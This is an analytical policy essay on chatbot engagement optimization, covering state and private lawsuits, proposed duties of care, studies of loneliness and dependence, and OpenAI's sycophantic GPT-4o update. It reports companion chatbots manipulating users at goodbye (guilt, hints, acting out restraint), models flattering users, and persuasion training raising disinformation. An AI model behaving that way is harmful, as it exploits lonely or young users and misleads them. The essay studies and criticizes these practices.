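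The states separately argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. None of the accounts of the suits mentions the company's promise about time spent, and the states don't have to rely on a promise to make this charge. Many state laws forbid unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and a practice that seriously harms consumers can be unfair even if the company never said anything false about it.

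Florida had made a similar accusation in June. According to the Miami Herald, the state argues in its complaint that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to maximize engagement and subscription revenue. The state also named Altman as a defendant. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, adds that Florida wants the court to find that OpenAI breached a duty of care to consumers. EPIC sees the case as proof that ordinary consumer law already covers AI.

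The charge that a firm optimized for engagement looks harder to prove than harm from particular conversations. The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how OpenAI's training could produce flattery, but not that anyone meant the flattery to lengthen conversations. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days. Internal messages could settle the question either way.

A victory for the states on safety claims alone might change OpenAI's marketing but not its metrics. A settlement could go further and require changes to the product, as Meta's settlement with nearly every state did in August. The allegations may already be partly out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of them may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that this version is any safer.

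OpenAI replied that it had built protections many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It also wants rules that cover the whole industry, "not just one company," according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That request is self-serving, but litigation is a limited remedy because a court order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals.

### Whether lawsuits make firms promise less

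Deception law gives firms a reason not to make promises about engagement, since a firm that makes none can't be accused of breaking one. After the October suits, a cautious lawyer might advise a chatbot company to delete its statement about time spent, or to replace it with a vaguer one about caring deeply for users. The loopholes in the existing promises may already reflect such caution, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it chose its wording for legal reasons.

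A firm that makes no promises is only partly protected from legal action, because a state can still bring an unfairness claim and injured users can sue over the product's design. Promises also have commercial value, as Anthropic's decision to advertise one during the Super Bowl shows.

Legislators can stop firms from staying silent by requiring disclosure. SB 243 requires companies to publish their procedures for conversations about suicide, and a company that describes them falsely could then be sued. A similar law could require each chatbot firm to publish the engagement metrics it uses in training, launch decisions and staff targets. Firms could still optimize for return rate, but they would have to disclose it, and rivals that did not optimize for it could point out the difference. None of the four state laws in the table requires firms to publish these metrics.

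### Private suits and whether a chatbot is a product

Families have sued chatbot companies on grounds that don't depend on the company having broken a promise. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after a long romantic involvement with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She argued, among other things, that the product's design was dangerous and that the company had failed to warn users.

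In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Treating the app as a product matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if it made no false statement. Lawyers could argue that a chatbot that pleads with users to stay is defective because the company could have used a safer design but chose one that kept people talking.

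No jury decided whether that was true of Character.AI. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. They didn't disclose the terms, so other firms can learn very little about what a similar design might cost them. The settlements presumably cost the companies something, but also ended the chance of an appeal ruling that would bind other courts.

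OpenAI faces a larger group of cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, sued that August, and the company has denied responsibility. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October 2026, after about a dozen earlier ones. California courts have combined many of the cases into one proceeding, so a ruling there on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect many families.

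States have also sued Character.AI. According to JCOTS, Kentucky's suit alleges that the company used deceptive and addictive designs to hook minors. Pennsylvania's suit concerns a chatbot that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry.

Private litigation has probably changed conduct more than the statutes have so far, since Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors while families were suing it. But a suit needs an injury serious enough to justify years of work and a link between that injury and the chatbot, so few people will sue over smaller harms such as lost sleep.

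### A general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues propose a broader duty for companion firms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. Firms would still have to follow specific rules, but doing so would not be enough to satisfy the duty. A company could stop its chatbot from ever making users feel guilty for saying goodbye and still breach the duty by training it to make lonely people dependent.

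Such a duty could therefore cover methods of engagement optimization that legislators hadn't anticipated. The *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, applies the idea to minors. It would require companies to "prioritize user safety over engagement and revenue optimization."

Firms would object that they can't tell in advance what such a duty requires. Fraser and colleagues expect this objection and cite Britain as a warning, where a broad duty of care for online platforms became a set of fairly specific rules that companies can follow to protect themselves. They suggest that regulators and industry could write guidance together, while courts used established ideas such as reasonableness to limit liability.

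A harder problem is deciding what a user's best interests are. OpenAI could argue that people return to ChatGPT because it helps them, and for many users that would be true. A court would need a way to distinguish those users from the ones who return because they find it hard to stop. The duty would work best where a company's own research had identified a harmful pattern and its managers had released the product anyway.

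### Free speech, delay and training

Firms could challenge chatbot statutes under the First Amendment by arguing that a chatbot's replies are speech that users have a right to receive. Judge Conway declined to accept this argument at an early stage of one case, but her decision doesn't bind other courts. In August, JCOTS thought it was too early to know whether firms would challenge the statutes.

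The First Amendment risk varies by rule. Washington's ban on excessive praise is vulnerable because the state would have to judge what the chatbot expresses. Idaho's ban on unpredictable rewards regulates something closer to a product feature. Courts also tend to accept requirements to disclose plain facts, which should help protect rules requiring notices and reminders to take breaks. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law restricting personalized social media feeds for minors, but blocked a provision on displaying like counts. Deception suits are the safest, since the First Amendment doesn't protect false commercial claims.

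Delay is a more practical objection. Almost two years passed between Setzer's death and the settlement with his mother, and chatbot firms may replace their models several times in that period. In the two-firm game, with a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, a fine that arrives after eight quarters deters only as well as an immediate fine 43% as large. Courts can compensate with heavier penalties, but a company that plans only six months ahead may discount later penalties even more steeply. Attorneys general also have small staffs and many other duties, as JCOTS points out, and no technical agency exists to clarify the vaguer terms in these laws. Letting users sue reduces dependence on public officials, but it puts the cost and stress of a case on people who may already be in crisis.

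The statutes also cover chatbot features much better than they cover training. None of the four in the table expressly forbids a firm to train on how often users return or to release whichever version produces the longest conversations. The statutes can still affect training, since a company that must stop its chatbot from pleading with users will probably train it not to plead. But the company can keep optimizing for engagement, and the model may learn a tactic that no legislature has listed. California's SB 1119 partly addresses this by requiring annual independent audits, with confidential reports to the attorney general.

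Adults would remain largely unprotected even then. JCOTS recommends that Virginia require easy exits and break reminders every two hours for all users, and a default model with limited sycophancy. Most states have concentrated on children, partly because of federal policy rather than evidence of harm. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from passing onerous AI laws but exempts child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of it.

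Congress can override state laws, which an executive order can't do by itself. By August 2026 Congress had not passed a chatbot law, though the House had approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which would require chatbots to remind minors to take a break after three hours. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would bar minors from using AI companions. The SAFE BOTs Act would also require a three-hour reminder for minors, but it would block states from regulating the same matters. Depending on how courts read that clause, it could override Oregon's ban on chatbots making teenagers feel guilty for leaving.

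## The view that engagement is the wrong thing to limit

Some critics think rules such as the three-hour break reminder in California's law and in the bills before Congress address the wrong problem. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued this in August 2026. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* opposes government caps on time and would let chatbot firms decide, as streaming services do, whether to remind users to take a break.

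### The case against limits

ITIF argues that families differ too much for a uniform rule. A feature that keeps one child up at night may help another study, and parents are better placed than legislators to know how it affects their own child. ITIF wants firms to give parents simple controls over time, notifications, rewards and flattery. A child can also get around a fixed cap by opening a second account.

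Heavy use may also mean that a chatbot is helping. OpenAI defends its tracking of return visits on this ground, and its spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company's aim was "healthy engagement." ITIF points out that a chatbot is available at hours when a lonely teenager may have nobody to call, and that much of rural America is short of mental health professionals. A cap on hours would fall hardest on the people who rely on chatbots most, including those with good reason to.

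Adults can also claim a right to choose companionship. OpenAI's staff debated this after 2020, when Replika ran on the company's model and some users became distraught once the app began charging for erotic messages. Some employees thought the arrangement was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

A limit that covers only minors creates a different problem, because the firm must find out who is a minor. Adults may then have to show identification, which some lack, or submit to a face scan. ITIF prefers a "child flag" that parents set once on a device. Digital-rights groups also criticize such restrictions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, objected to Meta's August settlement with the states.

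ITIF also rejects the comparison with tobacco. It argues that every cigarette harms the smoker, whereas chatbots differ from one another, and that research does not support calling them addictive. The strength of that argument depends on how heavy use affects people.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the best-known evidence in March and April 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users," who had ranked among its thousand heaviest users on at least one day. Software searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, so no person had to read them. A pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users.

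The two groups gave broadly similar survey answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The conversations differed more. Most power users rarely or never showed a given sign of emotional attachment, but a few showed it in over half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide these few, and the survey may have missed some of them because it was voluntary.

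*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study, a randomized trial, in detail. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and a subject for the daily conversations (personal, non-personal or the participant's own choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

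The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues, reported several differences between the assigned groups. For example, voice users were less lonely than text users after adjusting for time spent. But people assigned a voice also talked for longer, and adjusting for something the assignment changed can give misleading results. The revised abstract reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

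The pattern was clearer for time spent. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it at the end of the month, and their use was more problematic, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

This doesn't show that the extra time caused the harm, because the researchers did not randomize how long people chatted. They asked for five minutes, and anything beyond that was the participant's choice. People who socialized less at the outset tended to use the chatbot slightly more. Adjusting for starting levels partly corrects for this, but not for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup. The researchers also didn't measure dependence or problematic use until participants had chatted for a week, so they had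 no baseline for either. Without a group that used no chatbot, they could not separate the chatbot's effects from those of the holidays or the season.

The pattern was also modest, with time spent accounting for about 5% of the variation in how people's social contact changed. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides very little evidence about people who chat for hours.

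People randomly assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day on average, against 4.4 minutes for those assigned text. The more engaging design raised use by about 40% without significantly affecting the outcomes. This is mild evidence against the idea that time itself causes the harm, though an extra two minutes a day may be too little to matter.

### Evidence from later trials

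Later experiments randomized whether people used a chatbot at all, which supports firmer conclusions about cause. In one trial, researchers asked half of 12,365 French adults to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that this group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the other half. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. The result weakens the argument from usefulness, because a firm that measured only whether users liked its chatbot would have missed these effects.

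In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 active ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The longer break reduced loneliness by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and people saw others in person more often. Some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to ChatGPT. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

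The benefit of the break was larger for people who had held an account for longer, but not for people who had been using AI for more time each day. This weakens the case for capping hours, since the heaviest daily users should have gained most if hours were the problem. However, the trial probably missed people who would find it very hard to stop, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

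Smaller trials have been less worrying. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing a daily sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot, which did no better than journaling, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships and was less habit-forming than word games. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports on a study in which Replika users were still less lonely than a comparison group up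 to five months later.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged had slightly lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But the researchers measured that time only in the second survey, so isolation may have led people to the chatbot rather than the reverse.

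Together, these studies give some reason to worry that chatbots displace human company, especially when people use them for personal conversation. They do not identify a number of hours at which use becomes harmful, so a firm that promised a daily maximum would have to guess where to set it.

### Time, compulsion and manipulation

People debating engagement limits often confuse three things a limit could target. Total time is how long a user spends with a chatbot. Compulsive use is when she keeps going although she wants to stop or cut down. Manipulation is when the chatbot tries to keep her longer than she intended, such as by acting hurt when she says goodbye. A novelist may spend six hours a day with a chatbot without compulsion or manipulation, while a companion chatbot that begs a user to stay may manipulate her into only ten extra minutes a night.

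Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, showed that signs of compulsion can grow without long hours of use. They altered an open model to make it either warmer and more eager for a relationship or colder and more formal. About 2,000 British adults then talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the same period, sadness at the end of conversations grew faster among people using the relationship-seeking versions than among those using the colder ones.

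Across all versions of the chatbot, 23% of participants came to want it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependency, and estimated that one more person would develop the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version rather than a colder one. Because everyone followed the same schedule, a limit on hours would not have separated the riskier chatbots from the safer ones. The study doesn't show that these people were ill, and the relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on loneliness or mental health.

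Users' own accounts describe more serious compulsion. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who talked to chatbots until the early morning before work, had long wanted to quit, and finally cancelled the subscription. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of behavioral addiction in 248,830 Reddit posts and sorted the chatbots described in them into ten roles. Posts about chatbots as romantic partners often showed strong attachment. But signs of disruption to daily life were more common with chatbots in the role of coach (25%) or guardian (19%), which users also credited with practical help. It seems a chatbot can be both useful and hard to stop using. The researchers inferred these signs from posts and did not diagnose anyone, and people who post about their chatbots are unlikely to be typical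 users.

The objections to engagement limits have very different force against each target.

| Objection | Limit on total time | Limit on compulsive use | Limit on manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent use may be helpful | Strong | Weaker, since the user wants to cut down | Weak. A helpful chatbot has no need to plead |
| Adults may choose companionship | Strong | Moderate. The firm must judge what a user really wants | Weak. Pressure interferes with choice |
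| Age checks burden everyone | Strong if the limit covers only minors | Strong if the limit covers only minors | None if the limit covers all users |
| Nobody has shown that long hours cause harm | Strong | Moderate. Being unable to stop is itself a harm | Weak. The complaint is about the chatbot's conduct |
| The rule is too vague | Weak. Hours are easy to count | Strong | Moderate. The firm can list forbidden tactics |

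Limiting compulsive use is hard because a firm would have to identify the users affected. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people a week, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Finding them means analyzing private conversations for signs of distress, and some of them would not want to stop. A firm can offer tools to people who ask for help, but it can't credibly promise that nobody will use its chatbot compulsively.

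A promise not to manipulate users requires much less of the firm, which only has to control what its own chatbot does. The firm doesn't need to know a user's age, diagnose her or decide how she should spend her evenings. Respect for adult choice supports such a promise, since a user who says goodbye has already chosen to leave. Knox and colleagues distinguish between serving what someone wants now and what she wants on reflection, and give the example of handing a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. A firm might reasonably refuse to judge what users want on reflection, but a companion that pleads after a goodbye works against even what the user has just said she wants.

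The evidence that companions can ease loneliness doesn't weaken this promise either. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing having a companion both with having none and with having a more responsibly designed one. A lonely person may be better off with Replika than with no companion, but still worse off than she would be with a version that didn't keep her up at night.

ITIF concedes much of this point. It criticizes timed rewards that exploit children's inability to see that a product is manipulating them, and companions that turn "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a child fails to log in. It would still rely mainly on parental controls as the remedy. But it is hard to see how any family benefits from a companion that behaves this way, and parental controls don't protect adults. Experiments on manipulative farewells suggest that adults are susceptible to such tactics too.

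The vagueness objection is stronger. ITIF notes that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite while another finds them sycophantic, and a follow-up question can either help the user or just keep her talking. A firm can avoid much of this difficulty by naming specific acts. It could promise that its chatbot will not express hurt when a user says goodbye, claim to need her, hint at a secret to delay her leaving, or send messages that reproach her for staying away. The promise would need an exception for adults who ask for a jealous character in a story, and a careless firm could apply that exception too broadly.

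A list of forbidden acts will miss tactics that training produces by accident. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI tested several candidate versions on users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people preferred one version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, but OpenAI released it anyway. A stronger promise would therefore also bar the release of any version that fails a test for manipulation, no matter how much more often users return to it.

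Even a firm that perfectly kept a promise to limit engagement optimization could leave its users lonelier. Most people in Zhao and colleagues' trial used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and nothing in the results suggests that tricks were needed to keep them using it. They saw more of other people during the break from ChatGPT partly because they had to ask someone else for help.

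## What restraint costs a firm

A firm can easily keep a promise if it loses little by doing so, even when rivals are competing for the same users. People who trust firms to bind themselves expect restraint to earn enough loyalty to offset any losses, while people who want statutes expect it to drive users away. Chatbot firms could measure the effect by testing restrained versions against optimized ones, but they publish few such results. The public evidence comes mainly from two episodes at OpenAI, some academic experiments, an early paper by a companion firm, and a similar choice by Facebook in 2018.

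### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release a version of GPT-4o that users liked but its own staff had misgivings about. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had built many candidates for the update, kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Users preferred the candidate known inside the company as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

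HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team said HH felt off and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's 2 May account was different: some testers had found the model's behavior slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company went with the users' favorable response. It had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

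OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, 25 April. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

The restored version, called GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG, released in late March, was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back any further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in math, science and coding. A firm that shows restraint can therefore lose more than engagement, because withdrawing a flattering model also withdraws its other improvements.

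OpenAI has not published how much HH raised daily return, so nobody outside the company knows how much usage it would have given up by holding the model back. The A/B test clearly overstated HH's value, since OpenAI abandoned the model within three days. But GG remained the default for months without a comparable backlash. Users rejected flattery that was blatant enough to joke about but tolerated GG's milder form, which suggests that their complaints are a weak check on a firm that optimizes more carefully.

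After the episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. This is a meaningful limit on engagement optimization because it applies when keeping it would lose the company users.

### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI made a more deliberate attempt at restraint on 7 August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, but said it had also delivered other gains.

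Many users were unhappy when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Three days after GPT-5's launch, Altman said GPT-4o would return. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that OpenAI restored it only for paying users. Altman admitted that the company had "underestimated" how much people cared about the things they liked in GPT-4o, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

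OpenAI also changed GPT-5 itself. On 13 August Altman promised a warmer personality that most users would find less "annoying" than GPT-4o's, according to TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* (2025). But Search Engine Journal quoted a user who called the new model's kindness "surface-level." The protests resumed when OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a podcast host said during a live interview with Altman that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat.

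These users were objecting to a safer product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that a Stanford lab, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. The reaction is a poor measure of what reducing sycophancy cost OpenAI, because the company had also taken away users' choice of model without warning. Some people complained about broken workflows or suspected the company was steering them to cheaper models. There is no public count of how many subscribers cancelled. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time and has since passed a billion, so any loss was small next to the product's growth.

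OpenAI's managers nonetheless acted as if the cost was real, in August and again in the Code Orange memo in October. The episode also complicates the argument that subscriptions encourage restraint. Subscribers attached to the more sycophantic model could threaten to cancel, and OpenAI gave it back to them.

### Companions that plead at goodbye

Companion apps provide better evidence because researchers have tested specific tactics. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited 1,200 farewells on six apps. Each time, a language model posing as a user exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers coded the companion's reply.

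The audit found six tactics that companions used when users said goodbye. A companion might complain that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something she would miss, claim that her departure would hurt it, press her to answer a question, ignore the goodbye, or act out physically restraining her. At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, used none. The audit doesn't show whether the companies intended these replies or training produced them by accident.

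De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics' effects. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app. They rated on 100-point scales how likely they would be to stop using the app and whether the company deserved to be sued.

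| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds in chat afterward | Intention to quit | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 46 | 17 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 43 | 17 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 74 | 37 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 60 | 20 |
| Complains that she is leaving early | 43 | 48 | 16 |
| Says it needs her | 42 | 70 | 31 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. People stayed because they were curious, or because they were angry enough to argue, rather than because they enjoyed the conversation. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite to the chatbot, and one offered to talk again that evening.

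The harsher tactics look like bad business. When a chatbot claimed to need its users, they stayed 26 seconds longer than after a neutral reply, but their intention to quit rose by 24 points. A subscription app earns nothing from those seconds and could lose the subscriber, so a firm that sells subscriptions should be willing to give up this tactic even if every rival keeps it.

The hint kept people about six times as long as the neutral reply. They rated it as more manipulative, but it did not significantly increase their intention to quit, complain to others or support a lawsuit. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. Users' anger may therefore lead firms to drop the cruder tactics but keep the most effective one.

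Even so, a firm would probably lose little by giving up the hint. In three sets of chatbot conversations, only about 12% to 23% included a goodbye. If the hint adds 82 seconds to each of those, it adds roughly 10 to 19 seconds to the average conversation. Goodbyes were more common in long conversations, so the loss would be larger among heavy users. The experiments measured intentions to quit rather than actual cancellations. They also covered a single session, and a firm that used the same trick every night might gain less as users learned to recognize it.

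### Training for longer conversations

Chai's 2023 experiments suggest that optimizing for long conversations is not even the best way to keep users. Irvine and colleagues tested three versions of their reward model against an unmodified chatbot for 30 days. One favored replies that would keep the user talking. Another favored replies that the user would not ask the chatbot to regenerate, a rough sign that the reply was good enough. The third combined both criteria.

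| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training a chatbot to avoid unsatisfactory replies barely lengthened conversations, but it raised the return rate about twice as much as training for length did. Training for both raised the return rate by a further 5.6 percentage points, which is within the experiment's margin of error. If the same holds for modern companion chatbots, a firm could stop training on conversation length and lose few users. It would lose much more by giving up every signal that predicts return, including some that measure the chatbot's quality.

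Reply speed also affects engagement. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. A safety check that slowed every reply by a second could therefore shorten a companion firm's conversations more than some limits on manipulation would.

Training a model to please an audience can also make it less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model simulated twenty readers, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning messages. The more effective of two training methods also taught the models to predict what the readers thought of each message.

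With that method, misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.3% of the total for Qwen and from 2.3% to 2.6% for Llama. Disinformation in election messages rose from 5.7% to 7.2% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, the 189% increase that El and Zou highlight. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In Llama's social media posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% while the posts became more popular, so gaining popularity doesn't always require more deception.

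The gains give a rough idea of what a firm would lose by refusing to train this way. Qwen's trained version won 57.5% of social media contests against the original. If two firms split a market evenly and only one adopted the training, the other's share would fall from 50% to 42.5%, a loss of 15% of its customers. In most of the other tests the loss would have been smaller, and for Qwen's sales pitches it would have been about 1%. Real markets also depend on brands, habits and prices, which the simulation left out. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons. None of the tasks involved a continuing conversation, so gains of this size may not carry over to chatbots.

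### Facebook's 2018 feed change

Facebook shows what can happen after a firm publicly gives up one kind of engagement. In late 2017 it began showing fewer viral videos, and in January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced a larger overhaul of the News Feed, the stream of posts that users scroll through. The new feed would favor exchanges between friends and family over passive viewing, which he said was worse for people's well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reported that he presented the change as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but thought the business would benefit in the long run.

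Facebook (2018) reported that its changes in the last quarter of 2017 had cut use by about 50 million hours a day. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) put the cut at roughly 5% of the total. Daily users rose from 1.37 billion to 1.40 billion, although Nieman Lab noted that the company lost daily users in North America for the first time. Revenue for the quarter was 47% higher than a year earlier, and Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* reported that the average price of an ad had risen by 43%. Most of this growth had other causes, but it shows that a company that depends on advertising could absorb a 5% cut in time spent without visible harm.

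Facebook also had a much less publicized reason for the overhaul. Comments, likes and shares had been falling throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. The new system scored each post by the interactions it was likely to provoke, with one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and thirty for a substantial comment. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and daily user numbers mostly improved. CNN, which also saw internal documents, reported that the new metric quickly helped with the company's engagement problem.

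The content got worse in important ways. Posts from close friends became more prominent, and users found them more meaningful. But angry posts attract comments, and Hagey and Horwitz reported that publishers and political parties adapted to this. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. In surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

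Facebook's data scientists proposed fixes, including one that would stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of shares. The company adopted it for health and civic topics in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg said he was open to testing it but wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced the interactions counted by the new metric. Facebook had given up some time spent fairly easily because it was pursuing a different kind of engagement, which it resisted giving up. OpenAI is in a similar position because it has promised not to optimize for time spent but still tracks how often users return.

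### What a firm gains by holding back

Restraint can bring a firm trust, fewer lawsuits and subscribers who stay. Trust is the hardest of these to measure. HH embarrassed OpenAI only because users could recognize flattery. A firm earns little trust by giving up a method its users never notice, unless it can prove it has done so.

Restraint could save a firm a lot of money on lawsuits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI was facing five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, with many more to come. But those savings may come years later, and the most serious harm is concentrated among a few users. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A firm worried mainly about lawsuits might therefore build better safeguards for people in crisis and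 go on optimizing engagement for everyone else.

The evidence on whether restraint loses subscribers is mixed. Clingy replies to a goodbye make people want to quit, and Chai kept more users by avoiding bad replies than by prolonging conversations. But some of ChatGPT's paying users wanted the more flattering model back. Restraint seems to keep or lose subscribers depending on whether it removes something that annoys them or something they have grown attached to.

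### Whether assistants and companions play the same game

In the two-firm game, both firms would gain from an agreement to hold back if each earns 7 when both optimize, but not if each earns 11.

Assistants used for work are probably closer to 7. People have a limited number of spreadsheets to fix, so a more engaging ChatGPT mostly draws them away from Gemini or Claude.

A companion chatbot firm sells the relationship itself, and the time users spend on it can come from evenings with friends as well as from rival apps. Two firms that both make their characters warmer and harder to part with may therefore both grow. Limiting attachment would mean selling less of their product, and neither firm would probably gain if the other agreed to do the same.

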